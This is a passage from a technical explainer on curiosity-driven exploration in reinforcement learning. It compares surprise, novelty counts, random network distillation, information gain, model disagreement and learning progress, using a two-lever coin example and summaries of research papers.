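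| Lever | Pulls so far | Expected surprise | Information gain | Irreducible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.721 |
| A | 10 (9 heads) | 0.650 | 0.055 | 0.595 |
| A | 100 (90 heads) | 0.493 | 0.007 | 0.486 |
| A | Without limit | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| B | Any number | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

The irreducible part for lever A starts at 0.721 bits because the agent doesn't yet know the true bias and averages over every bias from 0 to 1.

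Expected surprise is the entropy of the next result, so it favours lever B, as plain entropy did. After one pull of A, whatever the result, the agent expects the same result again with probability two-thirds. The expected surprise of A therefore drops to 0.92 bits, and the agent moves to B and never comes back.

The same formula explains why surprise often works well. If nothing in the world is random, the irreducible entropy is zero and expected surprise equals information gain. Many video games are nearly deterministic. In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents that used inverse-model features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, even though they never received the score as a reward. The agents also tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of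 the game, which they could already predict.

Prediction error can mislead an agent even in a world without chance. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the shortage of examples is a good reason to explore. For instance, a computer's random number generator follows a fixed rule, but an agent that can't learn the rule will be as surprised by its numbers as by coin flips.

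### The noisy TV

Schmidhuber recognised the problem in his second 1991 paper. He wrote that in a partly random world, the controller will concentrate on what is inherently unpredictable and keep receiving reward, although the model can't be expected to improve. His remedy was to reward improvement in the model's predictions instead of surprise. Researchers now illustrate the problem with a noisy TV, a screen that shows endlessly unpredictable pictures from which the agent learns nothing.

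Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed this problem in their games, so they built a TV to test for it in a 3-D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and received a task reward of 1 at the goal and zero everywhere else. Agents given only the task reward never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

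The team then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested features from an inverse model and features from a network with fixed random weights. The TV drastically slowed learning with both, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough.

Inverse-model features had worked with white noise, but they didn't help here because the agent had a remote control. The agent couldn't influence the white noise, so the noise was useless for predicting the agent's action. A change of channel shows that the agent pressed the button, so the encoder has to represent something about the picture to detect the change.

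Noisy TVs also occur in ordinary games. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes one in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car moves to another maze. An agent with inverse-model curiosity kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. This raised its score, since banks sometimes appeared right under the car, but the car covered much less of the maze.

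### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to fix surprise by estimating how much of each error is noise and taking that amount off the reward. Their network makes two predictions for every number in the next observation, the value itself and the variance σ̂² of its likely error. The reward is the average over all these numbers of

(s − ŝ)² − ησ̂²

where s is the observed value, ŝ is the predicted value, and η sets how much noise to subtract. In its basic form, training minimises

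(s − ŝ)² / σ̂² + log σ̂²

A high variance estimate reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the second term, which penalizes the network for treating everything as noise. The total is smallest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. With η = 1, the average reward for pure noise is then zero.

In one test, agents explored a small grid world of four or six rooms, where one action turned on a "noisy TV" that filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places when the TV was available, while the noise-subtracting agent explored almost as well as without it. The method was also robust to a noisy TV in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders.

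A variance estimate can cancel the reward for something the agent could still learn, as the levers show. Let heads count as 1 and tails as 0. An agent that predicts 0.5 for lever B has an average squared error of 0.25, all of it noise, so a correct variance estimate brings the reward to zero. If the agent also predicts 0.5 for lever A, which lands heads 90% of the time, the average squared error is again 0.25. Here 0.09 is noise and 0.16 comes from the wrong prediction, so the reward should be 0.16. But the variance estimate is fitted to the same errors, and if it reaches 0.25 before the prediction improves, the reward for studying A falls to zero.

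Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where a curious agent needs them most. Without a TV, their basic version, which predicts pixels, explored less well than the methods that use better features. In Bank Heist, adding noise subtraction to the inverse-model agent made the car cover more of the maze but lowered the agent's score.

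Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, also point out that this kind of filter needs a massive amount of data before it works reliably, so noise dominates early exploration. They describe exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module is one of the older methods they compare with their own.

### Counting visits

An agent can avoid predicting the next observation by keeping a record of where it has been. The classic form of novelty adds a bonus for each situation x of

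β / √N(x)

where N(x) is the number of visits to x and β is the weight on the bonus. The fourth visit earns half as much as the first, and the hundredth earns a tenth. If the agent counts pulls of each lever, the bonuses stay equal as long as it pulls both equally often, so it keeps alternating. It doesn't get stuck at lever B, but half its pulls go there, since a count contains no information about what a lever can teach.

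Plain counts fail with images, because an agent almost never sees exactly the same image twice and nearly every count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. Their agent has a density model, which gives each image a probability based on the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of image x before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability the model gives the same image just after learning from it. If the model worked by counting, with N̂ visits to x out of n̂ in total, these would be

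ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a model assigns an image a probability of 0.02. If seeing the image once raises the probability to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, as if the agent had seen the image many times. Images that resemble familiar ones also get high pseudo-counts, because the model has already learned from them.

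Bellemare and colleagues checked this in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero on the first crossing. It then grew, on average, in proportion to the real count but remained only a fraction of its size.

"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" also proves that the information the density model gains from an image is never more than 1/N̂, where N̂ is the image's pseudo-count. A high pseudo-count therefore means the model has little left to learn from the image, but a low one doesn't guarantee that there is much to learn. The information is also only about how often different images appear, not about what the agent's actions do.

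### Random network distillation

Random Network Distillation, the method that Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures novelty without a density model. It uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers. These numbers have no meaning. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce them, and the reward is its error:

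r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor's error is small for observations like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. To check this, the team trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

This avoids two of the four causes of prediction error. The target always gives the same output for the same image, so randomness in the answer can't cause errors. The designer can also give both networks the same structure, so some setting of the predictor's weights would match the target exactly.

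One objection to that guarantee is that a predictor that learned to copy the target perfectly would make no errors on new images either, so the agent could no longer detect novelty. Burda and colleagues replied that ordinary training didn't generalise that far in their digit test. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of the method: the reward gradually disappears, and the results are sensitive to how the designer sets the target's random weights. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) changes the target so that its outputs are random samples from a normal distribution, to make the reward more consistent.

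### Novelty and the TV

Novelty handles lever B better than surprise does because the lever has only two results, and both soon become familiar. Novelty works less well for a TV with many pictures. Suppose the TV has 10,000 equally likely pictures and the agent counts each one separately. After 40,000 channel changes, the agent has seen each picture about four times, so the TV is still as novel as a room the agent has entered four times. If the pictures never repeat, the novelty never fades.

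Experiments with Random Network Distillation support this. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that agents using it got stuck watching their TV of photographs, and they suggest the cause was the large number of new images. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) reports a similar result in a maze with a TV, where an agent with an added memory of past surprises spent less time watching than one using the plain method. The agent with the memory was also the only curious agent in that test to do better than one with no intrinsic reward.

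Researchers had long believed that people aren't distracted by noisy TVs. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three discs under each image. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and each participant had to reach a goal five times. A short path led to one goal, and reaching either of the others was so unlikely that nobody would. Partway along the path, one disc led to a random image from a set of 50. From each image in that set, two discs led to another random image in the set and one led back to the path.

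The 57 participants in the analysis differed in how much their reachable goal was worth. Those who had found the 2-franc goal spent the most time among the random images, and their searches got no shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some who had found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring there, although they knew no goal was worth more. Most participants probably weren't lost, since 30 of the 57 could later draw the whole path.

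The team then fitted models of agents that sought novelty, surprise, information gain or only money. Novelty described most participants best, and information gain came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of choices in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. With many images, novelty stays high for people, as it does for an agent watching a TV, because a hundred random steps show each of the 50 images only about twice. An ideal seeker of information gain would lose interest once it had worked out that the steps were random.

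The experiment is weaker evidence about curiosity for its own sake. Participants knew that other goals existed, so those with the 2-franc goal had a good reason to search, though Modirshanechi and colleagues think they searched the random part too much. The model also has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the team presents it as a summary of what people did, without claiming that people think this way. An earlier paper from the same group, *Novelty is not surprise*, also found that novelty best fitted people's behaviour when they were looking for a reward. It suggests that people asked to draw the most accurate map might look for uncertainty instead.

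## Information gain: how much an observation would tell the agent

An agent that seeks surprise ends up pulling the fair lever, and an agent that counts its visits spends half its pulls there. Information gain avoids both problems because it measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Even an unpredictable result brings no reward if it doesn't change those beliefs.

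The statistician Lindley (1956) introduced information gain as a measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world." For a curious agent, each action is an experiment and the next observation is its result.

### Measuring a change of belief

Let θ again stand for how the world works. The agent holds beliefs p(θ) before an observation x and p(θ|x) after it. The information gain from x is the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

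gain(x) = D( p(θ|x) ‖ p(θ) )

The agent has to choose an action a before it sees x, so it averages over the results it thinks possible:

expected gain(a) = Σₓ p(x|a) D( p(θ|x, a) ‖ p(θ) )

This average is the mutual information between the next observation and θ, which is the amount that learning either one would reduce uncertainty about the other. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that it can be read in two ways. It is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about θ, so it measures how much of the gap the observation should close. It is also expected surprise minus the noise, which is the part of the next observation's uncertainty that would disappear if the agent knew θ.

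Some definitions use the fall in entropy instead of the KL divergence even for a single observation. The two measures have the same average but can differ for any one observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is fair. If the agent sees tails, the probability that the coin is fair rises to 36%. The entropy of its belief rises from 0.47 to 0.94 bits, while the KL divergence is 0.34 bits. An agent rewarded for reducing entropy would therefore be penalized for seeing this evidence against its opinion.

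### What a pull is worth

At lever A, the agent starts with a flat belief about the chance of heads. One result of heads turns it into a belief that rises in a straight line, with density 2θ. The gain is

∫₀¹ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits

Tails produces the mirror image and the same gain, so the expected gain is also 0.28 bits.

So far the agent has known that lever B is fair, but a real agent would have to learn this, say from 2,000 past pulls with 1,000 heads. Its expected gain from one more pull of B is then about 0.0004 bits. The next result is equally hard to predict at both levers, but the agent can expect to learn nearly 800 times as much from its first pull of A.

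The size of a gap is different from how much of it an action would close. With the eleven possible biases from the earlier example, the gap at lever A starts at about 3.5 bits, and the first pull of A is expected to close about a tenth of it, 0.36 bits. A pull with two possible results can't close more than 1 bit on average, and pulling lever B closes none of the gap at A.

After n pulls, the expected gain from the next pull is roughly 0.72/n bits. An agent that always chooses the larger gain therefore stays at lever A for about 2,000 pulls and then alternates between the levers forever. The gain never reaches zero, so the designer still has to decide when it is too small to be worth an action.

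### Why agents have to approximate

The levers are easy because each has one unknown number and two possible results. In a richer world, θ might be all the weights of a neural network that predicts the next image. Rainforth and colleagues call expected gain doubly intractable, because it is the average of

log p(x|θ) − log p(x)

over many values of θ and x, and p(x) is itself an average over every possible θ. The direct method imagines N results and, for each one, draws M more values of θ to estimate p(x). For most problems, reducing the mean squared error a hundredfold this way takes about a thousand times as much computing, compared with a hundred times for an ordinary average. An agent would have to do this for every action it considers, at every step.

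*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) makes information gain manageable to calculate by simplifying the agent's beliefs. Its world model is a Bayesian neural network in which each weight is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number. After each action, the agent uses one optimisation step to calculate how far the new observation would move these curves. It measures the movement by KL divergence, divides it by the typical divergence in recent experience, and adds the result, multiplied by a coefficient η, to the task reward.

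If σ stays the same, a weight whose mean moves by Δμ adds Δμ²/(2σ²) nats to the divergence (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Halving σ, the uncertainty about the weight, quadruples this amount, so a shift of 0.1 adds 0.18 bits when σ is 0.2 and 0.72 bits when σ is 0.1.

In three simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley, agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal. Agents with a prediction-error reward also did poorly, while those with VIME reached the goal in most cases. When η was too large, agents neglected the task to explore, but a wide range of values worked.

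VIME's beliefs are crude because the bell curves are independent, so the network can't represent that two weights are uncertain only in combination. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) supports this explanation. It replaced the independent curves with a richer approximation but kept the rest of the learning method, and the agent explored considerably more efficiently on all three tasks tested. Dividing by recent gains keeps VIME's reward at a useful scale late in training, but the reward then mainly reflects which observations taught the agent more than others, and no longer whether much is left to learn.

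### Models that disagree

A less computationally demanding way to represent beliefs is to train several world models and treat each as one hypothesis about how the world works. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) start each model with different random weights and train it on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The intrinsic reward is the variance of the models' predictions. These predictions converge where the agent has plenty of data, so the reward is larger where it has little.

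*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) proves that this kind of disagreement is exactly equal to expected information gain if it is measured as the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The table shows this calculation for five imaginary models.

| Lever | Each model's chance of heads | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
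|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before any pulls | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 1.00 bit | 0.74 bits | 0.26 bits |
| A, after many pulls | 88%, 89%, 90%, 91%, 92% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.002 bits |
| B, after many pulls | 50% from all five | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |

Five models already come close to the exact 0.28 bits for the first pull. At lever B, every model's prediction of the next result is as uncertain as possible, but the predictions are all the same, so the agent has no reason to pull. The equality holds only if the models fairly represent the agent's beliefs. If the models share a mistake, their predictions agree and the agent has no sign that it is wrong.

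Ensembles also require a lot of computation. In the robot experiments of *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), the method of Shyam and colleagues outperformed a less computationally demanding one only when its ensemble had 16 or more models. Since one visual model can take up a whole graphics processor, an ensemble may need as many processors as it has models.

### Planning towards disagreement

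VIME rewards an agent for information it has already received. The agent has to find something informative by chance, learn to go back, and then unlearn the habit once there is nothing more to learn there. Disagreement between models' predictions doesn't depend on the actual result, so an agent can calculate it for states it has only imagined.

MAX, an agent developed by Shyam and colleagues, uses its models as a simulator in which disagreement among them is the only reward. It finds a good sequence of actions in the simulator, acts in the real environment, and retrains the models on what it observes. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot explored a U-shaped maze. MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, when agents that learned only from real experience were about halfway. One of those agents had the same disagreement reward as MAX, so planning itself made a difference. In a separate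 test on a chain of 50 positions, random transitions at one end slowed MAX down, but it still explored the whole chain.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) extended this to agents that observe the world through images. Its agent, Plan2Explore, has one large world model that compresses each image into a short description and predicts how that description will change. Five small networks each predict the next image's features from the description, so the large model doesn't have to be duplicated. The agent trains its exploration behaviour on thousands of sequences generated by the world model, with the variance of the five predictions as the reward, and then collects real data.

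Using the variance amounts to assuming that noise is the same everywhere. If predictions follow bell curves, with variance v between the models' predictions and noise variance σ², the gain is approximately ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²). With v = 1, an observation provides 0.5 bits where σ² is 1 but only 0.007 bits where σ² is 100, because one noisy result reveals little about which model is right. Plan2Explore gives both observations the same reward. It will still leave a noisy TV once its predictors agree on the average picture, but it may stay too long before that.

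### Counting the same discovery twice

Plan2Explore also scores each step of an imagined sequence separately. Suppose an agent plans ten pulls of lever A. At 0.28 bits each they appear to be worth 2.8 bits, but the ten results together carry only 1.2 bits, because each pull leaves less for the next to teach. The correct total comes from the chain rule, which adds up the gain of every step given the steps before it:

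I(θ; x₁, …, x_T) = Σₜ I(θ; xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, turn this into a reward called Conditional Information Gain. They keep Plan2Explore's ensemble and its training, and change only the calculation of the reward. For step t it is

rₜ = log( disagreement at t + noise − the part that earlier steps explain )

The method finds the last term by checking whether the models deviate from their average in the same pattern as before. Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 4, with a noise level of 1. If the patterns are unrelated, the second step gives log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. If they are identical, the first step accounts for 3.2 of the second step's disagreement, and the second step gives only log₂ 1.8, or 0.8 bits. A robot would therefore learn more from visiting two unfamiliar corridors than from visiting one twice.

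The formula is a practical substitute for the chain rule. With five models, an agent can only learn which of the five is right, which is at most log₂ 5 bits, so one informative step could use up the whole reward. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by adding up the models' deviations over all the predicted features, but the result has no guaranteed relation to true information gain. When they removed this change, their agent stopped making progress early in an ant-robot maze. Without the correction for earlier steps, it still learned, but more slowly.

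Across twelve tasks in grid worlds and simulated robotics, the method had the best overall score. Its lead over Plan2Explore was largest where successive steps tended to repeat each other, though Plan2Explore reached full coverage first in one easy task. On the three grid tasks with a noisy TV, only these two methods kept succeeding, so the resistance to noise comes from the ensemble they share. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards, was less favourable. It judged each reward by how well the resulting world model supported later tasks. Simple disagreement had an average gain of 19.8% over nine settings, compared with 18.0% for MAX and 10.7% for Conditional Information Gain, so approximating information gain more closely in theory did not lead to a more useful world model.

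### Estimating gain without a world model

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, try to do without a predictor of the next situation. They also change what the agent wants, by subtracting a penalty for noise:

value of an action = expected information gain − λ × irreducible entropy

With the paper's λ of 0.5, the first pull of lever A has a value of 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08, and a pull of B has a value of −0.5. The agent starts with A, as an agent seeking only information gain would. But once it knows both levers, it keeps pulling A because A is more predictable, which gives A a value of −0.23 while B stays at −0.5.

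The system, PRIME, was meant to estimate information gain from the disagreement among several networks that predict future rewards. But the networks converged until their disagreement was about 10⁻⁷, so in practice the estimate is proportional to tanh²(1/√(N + 1)), where N is a count of earlier visits. For large N this is close to 1/N, which matches the levers, where the true gain also falls as 1/n. It is also consistent with the proof by Bellemare and colleagues that a pseudo-count bounds the information gain. But an agent that already knew lever B was fair would still get the full bonus for its first pull, because a count of visits can't include knowledge from any other source.

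Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME with the same settings on two small grids. In one, it caught 3.5 randomly moving butterflies per episode, compared with 3.3 for Random Network Distillation, 2.3 for random movement and 1.7 for ensemble disagreement. In the other, a maze, it found the exit in 79% of episodes during its best stretch, while the other two curious agents reached 100%. The results show that one reward can work in both a noisy world and a predictable one, but Random Network Distillation also worked in both without PRIME's added theory.

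### Information about what?

Every formula in this section contains θ, and the designer chooses what θ represents. Rainforth and colleagues note that expected information gain can be defined for almost any quantity, including the highest point of a function or the output of an algorithm.

The most important distinction is between information about the present state of the world and information about its lasting rules. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a cup of tea. "Is there milk in my tea?" is about a hidden state, which the agent can find out by looking in the cup. "What does milky tea taste like?" is about a rule, so the answer applies to every later cup. An agent loses its curiosity about a rule as it learns the rule, but it becomes curious about a state again whenever that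 state may have changed.

Curiosity about a state can cause the noisy-TV problem again, as curiosity about how the next pull would land did earlier. Suppose someone flips lever B's coin under a cup before each pull, and θ is the side now facing up. Every pull then gives the agent a full bit of information, so it never stops pulling. Furutanpey and Dustdar leave out information about the state for a similar reason, because when an agent can observe the whole state, the expected gain about it equals the entropy of the next state, including noise. Information gain protects an agent from noise only if θ excludes the facts that noise keeps changing.

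Restricting θ to lasting rules doesn't ensure that the rules are important. If one lever opens a door and another does nothing, but their biases are equally unknown, the first pull of each has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. An agent that perfectly maximizes information gain will study both equally.

### Combining information with goals

A task reward can direct an agent that seeks information gain toward a task. The robot in *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) plans 20 steps ahead, choosing the action sequence with the highest sum of expected reward and β times the information gain. It carries out the first action, then plans again.

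Active inference, a theory of behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, puts goals and information in the same units. The agent's preferences take the form of probabilities, as if it expected to experience what it wants, so an unwanted outcome counts as surprising. It prefers plans with low expected free energy, which means a high value of

expected log probability of the outcomes under its preferences
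+ expected information gain about hidden states
+ expected information gain about the world's rules

Researchers call these terms extrinsic value, salience and novelty, so "novelty" here means that there is something to learn about the rules, not that a place is rarely visited.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze with a small certain reward in one arm and a larger reward in the other, whose probability the rat did not know. When the probability was 50%, the rat tried the risky arm for about ten trials, learned the odds, and then mostly took the safe reward. When it was 75%, the rat stayed with the risky arm. Without the term that values learning the rules, a rat that chose with little randomness never discovered that the risky arm was better.

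In a second task, the risky arm gave a reward either 75% or 25% of the time, and a cue elsewhere in the maze revealed which. When the probability changed at random from trial to trial, the rat visited the cue first every time. When the probability stayed the same, the rat learned to skip the cue, because its curiosity ended once the cue could no longer change what it believed.

The sum has no β, but the preferences also set how much information matters relative to reward. In the first maze task, the large reward had a log preference of 4 and the starting point 0, so the rat acted as if it were e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to end a trial with the large reward as at the starting point. Doubling all the log preferences would halve the relative importance of information, and the theory does not determine their scale. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* pointed out that the model's behaviour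 depends on its starting beliefs and preferences, and one of them argued that it made no falsifiable predictions. Schwartenbeck and colleagues replied with further simulations in which the main pattern survived a change in how much the rat disliked missing a reward. They agreed that the rat's behaviour depends on these settings. An experimenter would have to estimate them from an animal's choices before using the theory to predict when the animal's curiosity should stop.

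## Learning progress: how fast the agent's predictions improve

Information gain takes a lot of computation when an agent's world model is a large neural network. Learning progress is easier to measure. It is the improvement in the agent's predictions, over time or from one observation, and the agent can estimate it from a record of its own errors.

For each of the two levers, the loss is the agent's average surprise per pull under the lever's true odds. At lever A, which lands heads 90% of the time, the loss falls from 1 bit before the first pull to 0.50 bits after ten typical pulls and 0.47 after a hundred. Progress averages about 0.05 bits per pull over the first ten pulls and 0.0003 over the next ninety. At lever B, the fair coin, the loss stays at 1 bit and progress is zero. Rewarding progress should therefore make an agent treat the levers as a curious person would. But the agent sees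 one result at a time and doesn't know the true odds, so it has to estimate its progress from noisy data.

### From errors to improvements

Schmidhuber made this change in his second 1991 paper, which defines curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions. He wanted the agent to avoid both the parts of the world it already predicted well and the parts where its predictions were unlikely to get better. As in his first system, the agent learns to predict the size of its world model's error, here with a separate confidence network. Both networks train after every step, and the reward is

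predicted error before training − predicted error after training

The reward is negative when the predicted error rises, so an agent gains nothing overall by letting its predictions decay and then relearning them. In a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed, the error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

A simpler version compares the world model's error on one observation before and after training on it. This can make noise look learnable. Suppose an agent moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each result. At lever B it predicts heads with probability 50%, sees heads, and moves to 55%. Its surprise at that result drops from 1 bit to 0.86, so it records 0.14 bits of progress, and it records about the same on later pulls. At lever A, once the prediction has reached 90%, the recorded progress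 averages 0.11 bits, so the agent would prefer B.

The same 1991 paper describes another measure that avoids this mistake. An extra network learns the average change in the world model's prediction, including its direction, and the reward is the size of that average. At lever B, the rises and falls of 5 percentage points cancel out. At lever A, the first pull raises the prediction by 5 points nine times out of ten and lowers it by 5 points otherwise, so the average change is a rise of 4 points.

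### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of data compression. An efficient code stores each result in about as many bits as the model's surprise at it, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) argues that any intelligent system with goals should want to compress its history of observations, because a short explanation of the past usually reflects a regularity that also helps predict the future. The reward is the number of bits saved:

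length of the history under the old model − length of the same history under the new model

An agent that expects heads half the time needs 100 bits to record 100 pulls of lever A that include 90 heads, while one that expects heads 90% of the time needs 47. Learning the odds therefore saves about 53 bits, minus the few bits needed to record the odds themselves. Recording 100 pulls of lever B takes 100 bits both before and after learning.

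Schmidhuber (2010) keeps the compressor separate from the part of the agent that chooses actions. That part learns to choose actions that lead to more improvement in the compressor. Because improvement is measured over the agent's whole history, the agent could also earn the reward by finding a pattern in old data without observing anything new. The disadvantage is that calculating the improvement exactly requires running two models over everything the agent has observed.

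### Robots that sort their own experience

A robot's prediction errors in different activities aren't comparable. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that a robot that compares them anyway will mistake a change of activity for learning. Suppose an agent that already knows lever A compares its latest errors with its previous ones, even when those came from a different lever. Each time it switches from lever B to lever A, its average loss drops from 1 bit to 0.47, so it records 0.53 bits of progress and earns reward without learning anything.

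Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within a region, which is a set of similar situations and actions. The robot forms the regions and uses them as follows:

1. It stores each experience as a list of numbers for what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds too many, the robot splits it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each half vary least.
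3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of squared errors. New regions inherit the list of the region they came from.
4. Progress in a region is the average error as it stood 15 predictions ago minus the average error now, with each average taken over about 25 predictions.
5. The robot considers a number of possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the one whose region has made the most recent progress. Typically 35% of its actions are random.

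Measured progress depends on how the regions are drawn. While both levers share a region, the agent averages their losses together. If it pulls them equally often, the average loss falls from 1 bit to 0.73, but the agent has no reason to prefer A, because both levers are in the improving region. Once the levers are in separate regions, only A's region shows progress. The splitting rule uses only how much outcomes vary, so a split isn't guaranteed to separate what the robot can learn from what it can't.

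The cuts worked well in their first experiment. A simulated two-wheeled robot emitted sounds whose pitch determined whether a toy moved at random, stood still or jumped to the robot. The robot tried to predict its distance from the toy. This was impossible when the toy moved at random, easy when it jumped to the robot, and harder but learnable when it stood still, because the distance then depended on the speeds of both wheels. The first cut, on pitch, isolated the easy sounds. A later cut separated the random zone from the harder but learnable one. The robot concentrated on the easy sounds, then moved to the learnable zone, and rarely chose the random one.

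For about the first 3,000 actions, a robot that acted at random made better predictions in the harder zone, because a third of its actions fell there while the curious robot was still practising the easy sounds. The curious robot then overtook it. Over 100 runs, the curious robot's error levelled off about 2.6 times sooner than the random robot's, and at a slightly lower value.

In the second experiment, a Sony robot dog lay on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite, bash or look at. It first moved its head about, then bit and bashed in all directions, and later bit and bashed the right toys. To see how reliable this sequence was, Oudeyer and colleagues trained a model of the mat on several thousand recorded actions and ran the robot in it 200 times. The full sequence appeared in 34% of runs. The robot learned to bite the right toy regularly in every run and to bash the right toy in 78%.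 The setup was simpler than most real situations, since the toys came to rest after each action and the robot only had to look one step ahead. No runs used a different reward for comparison, so the experiment shows an orderly sequence but not that learning progress produces it better than another kind of curiosity would.

### Do people follow their progress?

Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) propose in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* that the brain also rewards activities in which its predictions are improving. An infant would then rather learn how its arm movements move its hand than watch a wall, which is too easy to predict, or guess the colour of the next car, which it cannot learn to predict. This would explain why people often prefer tasks of medium difficulty, without requiring the brain to measure difficulty. Learning would also be a cause of curiosity as well as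 a result of it, because progress in an activity would make the learner want to continue.

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among learning activities. They offer the results as evidence that people use two signals, their competence, such as the percentage of answers they get right, and their learning progress. Both are easy to compute and can keep a person from working in vain on something unlearnable. The two can differ, because a beginner who gets most answers wrong may be improving faster than someone who gets most of them right.

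Other experiments find that both learning progress and novelty guide exploration. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. When they moved on, they chose the next environment partly by how much progress they expected to make there and partly by how new it looked. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), the same group reports a similar pattern among 102 children in the Netherlands who guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. Children who were more interested in making progress also learned better, though the correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

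It is also unclear whether a learner should avoid activities in which its predictions get worse. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula may be suboptimal and that the size of the change should count, whatever its direction. One possible reason is that worse predictions can mean there is something new to learn. If lever A switches without warning from 90% heads to 10%, the agent's loss jumps from 0.47 to 3.0 bits, its progress becomes strongly negative, and it leaves A. With absolute values it would stay, but it would also be rewarded for forgetting what it knows about A, and again for relearning it.

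### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues, whose criticism of noise filters came up earlier, cite the 2021 experiment as the inspiration for their own method, Learning Progress Monitoring. It uses two networks. A world model predicts the next observation from the current observation oₜ and action aₜ, and its error is

εₜ = log(mean squared error of the prediction)

An error model g learns what this error was, on average, for similar observations and actions before the world model's last update. It trains on a fixed-size queue of recorded errors. The reward is the expected old error minus the actual new one:

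rₜ = g(oₜ, aₜ) − εₜ

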